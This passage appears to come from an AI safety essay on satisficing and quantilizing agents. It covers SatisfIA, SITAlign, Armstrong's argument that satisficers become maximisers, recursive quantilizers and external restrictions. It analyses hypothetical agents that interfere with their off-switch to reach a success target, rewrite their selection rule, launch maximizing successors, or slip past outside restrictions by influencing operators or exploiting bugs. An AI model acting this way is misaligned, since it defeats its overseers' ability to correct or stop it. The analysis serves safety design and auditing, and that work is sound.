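*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region, such as a total of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. At every step, the agent picks any available action as a candidate, plus several correcting actions that pull the expected totals back towards the region. It then gives the freely chosen candidate as much probability as the target allows. Between steps, the agent shifts the region, and shrinks it where necessary, to keep it reachable. The expected totals fall inside the region if the model is correct, the target is feasible at the start, and the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one.

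Safety criteria guide the choice of candidates. One proposed criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or if something inside it failed. In a world without chance, where every action leads to a different future, this is the logarithm of the number of futures open to the agent. An agent with two choices at each of ten steps has 1,024 possible futures. If a password for the payment system gives the agent four choices per step, the number of possible futures rises to about a million, and its disordering potential doubles. The criterion would therefore count against taking the password, even if the agent never used it. Another criterion compares the agent's choices with a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing similar work.

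Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these criteria outright, because that would bring back the unintended consequences of optimization. They recommend applying the soft preference to a weighted sum of the criteria, using e^(−β × weighted sum). Like the designers of quantilizers, they think a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

The reported tests concern the amount of computation required. To set up its ranges, the agent has to find a small set of reference policies. In random tree-shaped worlds with two actions per step, the number of attempts this took grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. Preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggested that an agent can learn these policies instead of calculating them. Neither result shows that the safety criteria make an agent safer. SatisfIA plans to run simulations in gridworlds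 designed for AI safety research.

### Why not just draw from everything that passes?

Heitzig objects to choosing uniformly at random because harmful ways of succeeding may be common. That is also a reason to filter the options before drawing one at random, provided somebody can list them.

For long tasks, an agent can't test every policy and draw at random from those that pass. With four actions and 50 situations, there are 4^50, or about 10^30, policies. An aspiration-based agent doesn't need to list them, because it carries its target forward and considers only the actions available at each step. However, the target applies to the average result, so a single result can miss it. This matters less to a household that buys apples every week, because the deviations even out, than to a company that clears a backlog once. Dima and colleagues therefore treat low variance as a further criterion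 for choosing actions.

A modest target can still bring the agent into conflict with people. In a comment on Heitzig's post *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, a reader argued that mismatched goals are the real problem and that maximization is a distraction. The reader said that an agent whose goal is only a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to be more certain of getting them, but agreed that a bounded goal would be much less dangerous than an unbounded one. Heitzig answered that avoiding maximization is necessary for safety but not sufficient. His team also sets the required probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent doesn't try to maximize that probability.

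This answer works as long as a cooperative agent can reach the required probability. Suppose the agent needs a 90% chance of finishing a task. If an ordinary plan has a 95% chance of success, the agent doesn't need to do anything drastic. But if there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first, any plan that leaves the switch alone has at most an 80% chance of success, so every way of reaching 90% includes some chance of interfering with the switch. The designer should therefore count being switched off as an acceptable ending, or set a requirement the agent can meet without resisting. Heitzig has also argued that such systems should refuse tasks that are likely to conflict with other people's goals, which requires a separate test of the task itself.

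Another reader doubted that a coherent agent can avoid maximizing, since any consistent behaviour can be described as maximizing something. Heitzig agreed that one can always construct a function afterwards that the behaviour maximizes, for instance by giving 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to everything else. He considers this harmless, but he worries about a program that starts with a function and searches for the behaviour that maximizes it.

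### Thresholds while a language model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade et al., 2025) applies thresholds at inference time, while a language model is writing its answer. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes a primary reward, such as helpfulness, and requires secondary rewards, such as harmlessness, only to reach set levels. Developers can therefore change the levels without retraining the model.

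A small model, Zephyr-7B-β, wrote 20 responses to each prompt in a test of whether reaching a certain harmlessness score could be enough. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which suggested −12 as a threshold.

SITAlign writes one token at a time. For each of ten likely next tokens z, it estimates the rewards of the finished response, and then draws a token with probability proportional to

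p(z) × e^((Q₁(z) + λQ₂(z))/τ).

Here p is the probability under the starting model, Q₁ and Q₂ are the expected primary and secondary rewards, and τ sets how closely the method stays to the starting model. The weight λ is zero if the secondary reward already meets its threshold and rises if it does not, so the method treats the threshold as a soft preference.

The method applies the threshold to an average, so individual responses can fall below it. Suppose a model is equally likely to give two responses, one with a helpfulness of 1 and a harmlessness of −16, and the other with 0 and −8. With τ = 1 and no threshold, the first response gets 73% of the probability. A threshold of −12 raises λ to 1/8, which makes the two equally likely. The average harmlessness is now exactly −12, but half of the responses still have a harmlessness of −16, and a filter on finished responses would discard them.

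Chehade and colleagues set the thresholds so that GPT-4 rated SITAlign's responses at least as good as the baseline's on the secondary measure half the time. On a safety dataset, SITAlign then beat an earlier method, which maximizes a weighted sum of rewards, by 22.3% on helpfulness. The earlier method scored higher on harmlessness, as expected of a method that keeps increasing it. Raising SITAlign's threshold reduced helpfulness and slightly improved harmlessness until it levelled off. GPT-4 helped justify the thresholds and also judged the results, so errors in its judgement could affect both.

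SITAlign is only half a satisficer, because its threshold doesn't protect against errors in the primary reward. The pull towards the starting model limits the effect of these errors, but the proven bound on how far SITAlign can drift from that model grows with the number of tokens. The software also approximates λ to save time, so responses may fall below the threshold even on average. Chehade and colleagues left open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization of rewards. A designer who distrusts both rewards could let the model write complete responses normally, discard any that score below a threshold on either reward, and draw at random from the rest.

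### When nothing passes every filter

Every added filter makes it more likely that no option survives. If each of five independent filters passes half of the proposals, only one in 32 passes them all, and a batch of 20 proposals contains no survivor 53% of the time. In the ticket example, requiring 94 confirmations and an impact of at most 100 is enough to rule out every plan, because E is the only plan that gets 94 confirmations and its impact is 198.

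If no option passes the filters, the agent can stop, ask a person, or relax a limit. Stopping is the best default when an unfinished task does less harm than a bad plan, as with a backlog of tickets. The agent should report which filter removed each option so that the company can see what to change. An aspiration-based agent can often give this report before it acts, because its target is achievable only if it lies within the initial range. For example, a ticket agent with a target of 96 confirmations can see at once that no plan offers more than 95. Stopping partway through a task may cause harm, so the designer has to specify a safe way to stop at each stage.

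Asking makes sense when someone has time to answer and the near misses differ in ways a person can judge. Here the agent would show that B is one confirmation short and E exceeds the impact limit by 98, and most managers would immediately choose B. If there are hundreds of near misses, the agent should show a random sample, because if it picks the most persuasive ones, it is optimizing again, now for approval.

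Relaxing a limit automatically is the riskiest of these responses, because the result depends on which limit is relaxed. Lowering the threshold to 93 admits B, while raising the impact limit to 198 admits E. Relaxing a limit in small steps also makes the agent optimize again. If it lowers the threshold by one confirmation at a time until a plan passes, it takes the highest-scoring plan within the impact limit. If it raises the impact limit one unit at a time, it takes the plan with the least impact among those that meet the threshold. Either way, usually only one plan passes, so the random draw has no effect.

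A designer who wants the agent to relax its filters automatically should fix the order, the size of the steps and a final limit before the agent sees any proposals. For example, the ticket agent might be allowed to lower the threshold once, from 94 to 90, but never to raise the impact limit. A, B and C would then pass, and the agent would draw from all three. The agent should not be allowed to relax limits that protect other people, such as a ban on unauthorized payments.

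An auditor should record how often no option passes the filters and what happens next. If the agent relaxes a limit in most of its tasks, the relaxed value is the real limit, and the auditor should test the agent at that value. If people approve nearly every exception within seconds, asking them has much the same effect as relaxing the limit automatically, but takes longer.

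## Whether the agent would keep its selection rule

A selection rule limits an agent only while the agent follows it. An agent that can edit its own software, or write and launch another agent, can replace the rule as one step of an ordinary plan. Such a plan goes through the same acceptance test as any other, so whether the rule survives depends on whether plans that replace it pass the test and how often the current rule selects them.

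### Armstrong's argument of 2011

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has a very easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility meets the threshold. With a target of nine paperclips, for instance, it is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. The argument has four steps:

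1. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Having a maximizer at work is therefore worth at least as much, in expectation, as having a satisficer at work.
2. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches the target, a maximizer in its place would do at least as well, so becoming a maximizer also reaches the target.
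3. The strategy may be complicated, but rewriting itself is simple for an agent that can already improve itself.
4. Becoming a maximizer is then the easier way to reach the target, so the agent does it.

Armstrong allowed one exception to step 1, for cases where other agents punish an agent for being a maximizer. A reader also objected that a satisficer might prefer a certain 20 paperclips to a gamble with a 90% chance of an astronomical number and a 10% chance of none. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer can be more cautious, but replied that this caution makes it worse at maximizing expected utility. Both options clear a threshold of nine, so the agent's tie-break decides between them.

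The ticket example fits the first two steps. Under Test 2, an agent that draws uniformly from the acceptable plans averages 92.5 confirmations, while a maximizer gets 95 by issuing refunds. Both exceed the threshold of 90, so the agent would accept either as its successor.

Step 4 doesn't follow from a threshold alone. The agent is allowed to become a maximizer if that option is acceptable, but to conclude that it will, Armstrong needs a selection rule that favours easy options. Under the least-effort rule, the conclusion follows whenever rewriting takes less work than every other acceptable plan. Under the first-found rule, it follows only if the proposal generator produces the rewrite before any other acceptable option. Under a uniform draw, the chance of conversion is the share of acceptable options that include a maximizer. That share could be large, because there are many ways to write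 a maximizer and the draw counts each separately.

### The game show

A reader called BruceyB gave a case where the agent has a positive reason to switch rules. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

As a satisficer, she takes the nine because they meet her target, so her expected result before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would wait for the ten, giving an expected result of (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets the target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

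The example assumes that she takes the first acceptable prize. When the host offers nine paperclips, waiting for ten also meets her threshold, so she could wait if she used a different tie-breaking rule.

| What she does if she wins the toss | Average prize after a win | Expected result before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nine | 9 | 8.5 |
| Picks at random between taking the nine and waiting | 9.5 | 8.75 |
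| Waits for the ten | 10 | 9 |

A random tie-break still falls short, and only an agent that is certain to wait reaches the target. She has a reason to switch rules only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than nine. At 8.5 or below, she can keep her current rule, and above nine, no strategy is good enough.

Even then, she doesn't have to become a maximizer. She can get the same result of nine by committing only to refuse the first prize, which leaves the rest of her behaviour unchanged. An agent has a stronger reason to become a maximizer when it expects many such choices and can't work them all out in advance, because a general instruction to maximize covers choices it hasn't foreseen. Armstrong added this point to his post after reading the example.

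### Replies to the argument

Some readers asked why an agent that already expects to exceed its threshold would change anything. It has no need to, and a designer can make this more common by setting modest targets. But the threshold also gives the agent no reason to refuse a change. Armstrong also pointed out that an agent that always counted staying as it is as good enough would never get anything done.

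He had tried to design an agent that cares about continuing to meet its threshold, but couldn't get it to work. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can reach the threshold once and then blind itself or switch itself off. It then receives no new information, so its estimate never falls.

Another reply was that a sensible satisficer has a bounded utility function. Armstrong's agent caps the expected number of paperclips, so its score is min(E[paperclips], 9). A bounded agent caps the number of paperclips before taking the expectation, so its score is E[min(paperclips, 9)]. A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces ten in expectation, so Armstrong's agent accepts it. The bounded agent values the gamble at almost nothing and makes nine paperclips instead.

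A cap on the number of paperclips also removes the agent's motive to rewrite herself in the game show. Ten paperclips now count as nine, so taking the first prize and waiting are both worth 8.5. But an agent with a capped utility is already a maximizer, as noted in the discussion of Armstrong's button. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the danger with an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The AI ranks a 0.9999 chance of a pink car above a 0.999 chance, so it can always gain by using more resources to become more certain.

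The most useful reply for a designer is to have the agent apply its threshold to whole policies before it observes anything. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses in advance a policy that covers everything it might observe, then follows it. On the game show, such an agent compares the policies "take the nine" and "wait for the ten" before the toss. Only waiting meets the target of nine, so the agent waits and doesn't have to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that a policy-level satisficer would behave like a maximizer in many situations. A reader answered that it stays closer to the original design than a maximizer does, because its tie-break still applies whenever several policies pass. With a target of 8.5, for example, both policies pass, and the agent can choose between them by any rule its designer likes.

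An agent that chooses whole policies therefore lacks the motive it has in the game show. But building a maximizer to do the work is also a policy, and it may still be acceptable to the agent.

An agent that must meet several thresholds at once is harder to replace with a maximizer. If the ticket agent must get 90 confirmations and also give away no money, a successor that maximizes confirmations fails because it issues refunds. In reply to a similar suggestion, Armstrong said that the agent could combine its requirements into a single score, such as the smallest margin by which it meets any of them, and become a maximizer of that score. That maximizer would at least respect every requirement the designer wrote down, but it would still sacrifice anything the designer left out if doing so raised the score.

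### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it approves of building another agent that uses it. It is reflectively stable if the agent approves only of building agents that use it. Arbital's *Reflective stability* lists the expected-utility satisficer as consistent but not stable. It lists a goal that concerns only paperclips as stable, since a paperclip maximizer builds only other paperclip maximizers. Stability is therefore not a virtue in itself, because a bad goal can be stable too.

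A satisficer approves any policy with an expected utility of at least θ. It therefore approves of building a similar satisficer if it expects that satisficer to reach θ, and it approves of building a maximizer on the same condition. In the game show, an agent that applies its threshold one move at a time is not even consistent, because it expects a copy of itself to get only 8.5.

A satisficer can also accept changes that make its policy worse. Arbital's *Other-izing* gives the example of a satisficer that requires an expected utility of 0.95 and has a policy worth 0.98. It would also accept a mixture of that policy with a worthless one, as long as the worthless policy's probability is at most 1 − 0.95/0.98, or about 3%. The same entry describes a "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. A meliorizer can approve of another meliorizer, but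 it isn't stable either, because becoming a maximizer may count as an improvement.

A satisficer may build a maximizer, which would then have no reason to build a satisficer that would score lower. Even a small chance of this change at each revision therefore adds up over many revisions, like the chance of escaping an effort penalty in Kinniment's proposal.

A satisficing agent could start maximizing in parts of its reasoning without changing its main selection rule. Arbital points out that many steps in an agent's reasoning involve choosing from a ranked list, and that taking the top item is as easy to program as taking a random item from near the top. An agent that writes its own helper routines could therefore make many of them small maximizers.

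### How a small tolerance can grow

Even maximizers keep their performance under self-modification only if they maximize perfectly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that the option to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option can harm an agent that sometimes settles for slightly less than the best.

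In the model, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step. An ε-optimizer chooses policies whose total discounted value is within ε of the best available. A satisficer whose threshold is ε below the best possible total is an ε-optimizer.

Suppose the agent changes itself in a way that will lose an amount δ from step t onwards, measured at step t. Measured at the first step, this loss is only γ^(t−1)δ. The agent tolerates any loss up to ε at the first step, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ).

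With γ = 0.95, the most an agent can earn is 20. If it tolerates a loss of 0.1 at the start, its successor at step 50 may lose up to 1.2, and its successor at step 100 up to 16. The bound on the loss reaches 20 by step 105, so the agent may be worthless by then.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth for perfect optimizers whose knowledge of the utility function, the environment or the discount factor is slightly wrong. These agents lose no more with self-modification than without it, because they never accept a change that looks worse to them.

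This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. Their agent can make any modification at any time, nobody corrects it, and its utility function doesn't count modification as good or bad in itself. The result means that a threshold on discounted value does very little to constrain what the agent's distant successors will do. It allows the agent to become a maximizer, or to become useless if that happens late enough.

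### Why a random draw is hard to keep

The expected score of a random draw is the average of its options' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of those scores. In the ticket example, the uniform draw averages 92.5 confirmations, while always issuing refunds gets 95. An agent that judges its selection rule by expected score therefore has no reason to prefer drawing at random, and it is indifferent only if all the options in the draw have the same score.

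Such an agent also has a reason to undo the draw afterwards. Suppose the agent can redraw without losing anything, and does so whenever a fresh draw looks better than its current plan. A fresh draw is worth 92.5 on average, so the agent gives up A (92) and C (90). That leaves B and E, which average 94, so it gives up B (93) too. The agent keeps drawing until it gets E, the refunds. A satisficer doesn't need to redraw, because every plan in the draw meets its threshold, but redrawing wouldn't violate the threshold.

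Drawing has an advantage only if the agent doubts its score and takes that doubt into account when it compares rules. Suppose staff choose each of the four plans equally often, and their plans do hidden harm worth at most three confirmations on average. In the worst case, one plan does all of this harm, which is then worth 12 confirmations each time that plan is used. An agent that always issues refunds can guarantee only 95 − 12 = 83. An agent that draws uniformly picks the harmful plan a quarter of the time, so it can guarantee 92.5 − 3 = 89.5. The draw has a better guarantee than any single plan, so an agent that judges rules by their guarantees has a reason not to become a maximizer.

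Arbital makes a similar case for the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. A quantilizer acts as if an adversary could make improbable outcomes very bad, so it avoids steering the future towards any one of them. According to the entry, this means it is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer or build a stronger optimizer as to stay as it is.

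This defence covers the choice of the rule but not what happens after the draw. Once the agent has drawn plan B, its guarantee is only 93 − 12 = 81, because the harmful plan might be B, while a fresh draw still guarantees 89.5. An agent that recalculates after each draw will therefore always want to draw again. To avoid this, it has to evaluate drawing a plan and carrying it out as a single policy, and not reconsider after the draw.

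### Rules that rank by effort or impact

An agent that follows the least-effort rule already maximizes a score that combines effort with the acceptance test. Whether it keeps the rule depends on whose effort the score includes. If the score includes all the resulting work, whoever does it, an unrestrained successor would usually score badly, so the agent has a reason to build only successors that also save work. If the score includes only the agent's own work, the agent gains by handing the task to any successor it can start with little effort. This is the uncounted delegation discussed earlier, and step 4 of Armstrong's argument holds here as he stated it. Arbital compares this case to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the job because that takes less effort.

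An agent using the least-impact rule would keep it under a similar condition. If the impact measure covers everything a successor will do, and the agent can predict those actions, building a maximizer ranks near the bottom of the agent's options. But if the measure counts only the agent's own messages and account changes, rewriting its own code may count as no impact.

A stable rule also keeps its faults. Yudkowsky (2016) calls a property a *reflectively consistent degree of freedom* if it can take several forms and an agent with any one of them wants to keep that form. An impact measure can be such a property. An agent that counts a $5,000 refund and a $5 refund as one change each would see no error to correct, and would pass the measure on to its successors. The designer therefore has to find the error before the agent can protect it.

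### Successors as options in the draw

A designer can treat every plan that creates or changes an agent as an ordinary option, with the probability it has in the base distribution. If staff launch an automatic optimizer in one task out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so in at most 1% of tasks. Staff can't rewrite the agent into a maximizer, so a base distribution that describes only their behaviour gives that option a probability of zero, and the quantilizer never chooses it. But staff do write scripts and hire contractors, and some of what they set up may optimize hard.

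The limit applies only to the decision to create a successor, not to the successor's later actions. One unlucky draw can produce a maximizer that then makes thousands of choices without any draw. If the successor is also a quantilizer, the factors multiply, as they do when an agent draws at every step of a plan. Two generations with q = 0.1 can make a particular combination of successor and plan 100 times as likely as it is under the two base distributions.

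Under a rule proposed on Arbital, an agent that may optimize only to a certain degree could build another agent with the same limit, but the power of any stronger optimizer it created, deliberately or not, would count against its own limit. Nobody has yet found a good way to measure that power, so for now the rule states what a design should achieve but not how to achieve it.

### Recursive quantilization

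In 2018, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using quantilization to choose a quantilizer's own parts. A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and people may not know a safe one. The system could learn one by searching, but searching too hard may turn up a distribution that only looks safe. Demski therefore suggested quantilizing that search too. The search then needs its own base distribution, which has to be chosen in the same way, and so on through further levels.

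Demski (2020), in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, gave a more precise version. The system selects among question-answering programs, each of which can answer ordinary questions, propose a safe distribution over such programs, and propose a way to score them. The process runs as follows:

1. People supply an initial safe distribution over programs and an initial scoring function.
2. The system quantilizes with these, which gives a new distribution over programs.
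3. It draws two programs independently from the new distribution, and takes a scoring function from one and a safe distribution from the other.
4. It quantilizes again with these two parts, and repeats the last two steps until another round changes nothing.

No program judges itself, and people's feedback directly shapes the first round. People can mark down programs that behave badly and programs that fail to penalize bad behaviour in others. A program that would drop the mild selection rule should therefore lose marks at every level.

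Demski went on to explain that the approach might fail because the usual bound on the chance of catastrophe covers only one round of quantilizing. If each round's output serves as the next round's base distribution and nothing else improves, the bound grows by a factor of 1/q every round. With q = 0.1 and an initial chance of one in a million, the bound reaches 100% after six rounds.

Random choices can also cause drift. One poor scoring function leads the process to select a poor program, which then supplies parts for later rounds, and the process may not correct the error. Demski added that there may be many consistent sets of values, most of them wrong. The wrong sets' share of the safe distribution might then exceed q, which would push the bound above 100% after a single round, so it would guarantee nothing.

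In a comment, Demski suggested two repairs. The system could sample only programs close to the current one, so that catastrophic changes are rare. It could also stop unless each round is clearly better than the last, for instance by halving the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 0.1% in the first round and halves in each later round, the total stays below 0.2% however many rounds there are. But earlier programs in the chain make these estimates, and one bad estimate can defeat the whole scheme. Demski has come to suspect that quantilizers are the wrong starting point. The proposal describes how a system could apply its rule to itself at every level, but no one has yet proved that the rule stays mild when it does.

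### The doubly bounded satisficer

Armstrong's argument depends on the satisficer having only a minimum threshold, because raising expected utility can then never make an option unacceptable. In 2017 he described a doubly bounded satisficer, whose expected utility must lie between a lower and an upper limit. This agent could not accept becoming a maximizer if doing so would raise its expected utility above the upper limit. A reader of the 2011 post had suggested nearly the same rule, with a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise.

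The ticket agent's limits could be 90 and 94 expected confirmations. Always issuing refunds gives 95, so the agent rejects it, but issuing refunds 80% of the time and following plan C otherwise gives exactly 94. Armstrong (2017) acknowledged in *Agents that don't become maximisers* that his design has this weakness: it excludes the extreme policy but permits a mixture of that policy with an inefficient one. An upper limit on expected utility also excludes only maximizers of that utility, so the agent could still become a maximizer of something else, such as the probability that the final number of confirmations falls within the range.

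The agent would not keep its own design either. In a variant of Armstrong's example, it has three actions worth 0, 4 and 11, and its expected utility must be strictly between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random before it chooses. If only the actions worth 0 and 4 remain, it cannot get more than 4, so it has no acceptable choice. It therefore has a reason to change itself before the removal. One acceptable successor would choose 4 over 0, 11 over 4, and 0 over 11, for an expected utility of (4 + 11 + 0)/3 = 5. These preferences are circular, so no expected-utility maximizer could have them.

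The agent may also avoid information, because new information can push its expectation out of the range. Armstrong called the design highly unstable and expected it to turn into something else very quickly. The design is a counterexample to the claim that every self-modifying agent becomes a maximizer, but it offers no way to keep an agent's selection rule from changing. The SatisfIA project's aspiration-based agents also use targets with an upper limit, so the same questions apply to them if they can modify themselves.

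### Restrictions outside the agent

A designer can also put the rule in a separate program that the agent has no permission to edit. The agent proposes plans, and the program applies the filters, draws one plan and returns it for the agent to carry out. The agent also has no permission to ask for another draw. This works whether or not the agent approves of the rule, so the designer doesn't need a reflectively stable design.

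Preventing the agent from editing its selection rule protects how it chooses between plans, but doesn't limit what the chosen plan contains. Readers of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* noted that a satisficer without access to its own code could build a maximizer instead, which might keep running after the satisficer stopped. One added that a paperclip-making machine that copies itself would be extremely dangerous even if it were nowhere near a maximizer. The agent's permissions therefore have to restrict launching agents, running new code and buying services, as well as editing the selection rule.

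According to Arbital, guaranteeing mildness would require every step of the agent's reasoning to run on fixed, known algorithms that don't maximize. The agent also couldn't set up anything in its environment more complicated than a pocket calculator. A ticket agent that sends only replies from an approved list might meet these conditions, but an agent that writes software can't.

Tětek and colleagues list less direct routes around an outside restriction, such as influencing the operator, shaping the development of a later AI, or exploiting bugs. They think that an agent in a complex environment might, over time, expand a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one. An outside restriction therefore protects only against the routes its designer knows about, and it protects less as the agent gets better at finding others. One of Demski's readers suggested having the system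 fall back on a safe baseline policy in any situation outside an approved list, which people can extend as they gain confidence. This closes unfamiliar routes by default, but it makes the agent less useful while the list is short.

An auditor can test whether the agent would keep its rule by giving it write access to a copy of its settings in a sandbox. In one set of runs, the current rule and a rule that takes the highest score should both reach the threshold, so that the agent has permission to switch but no need to. In another set, only the highest-score rule should reach it, as on the game show, and the agent should report failure instead of changing its settings. If the agent never switches in sixty runs, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, only switching rates above about 5%, and an agent that switched at that rate would very likely become a maximizer within a few dozen revisions.
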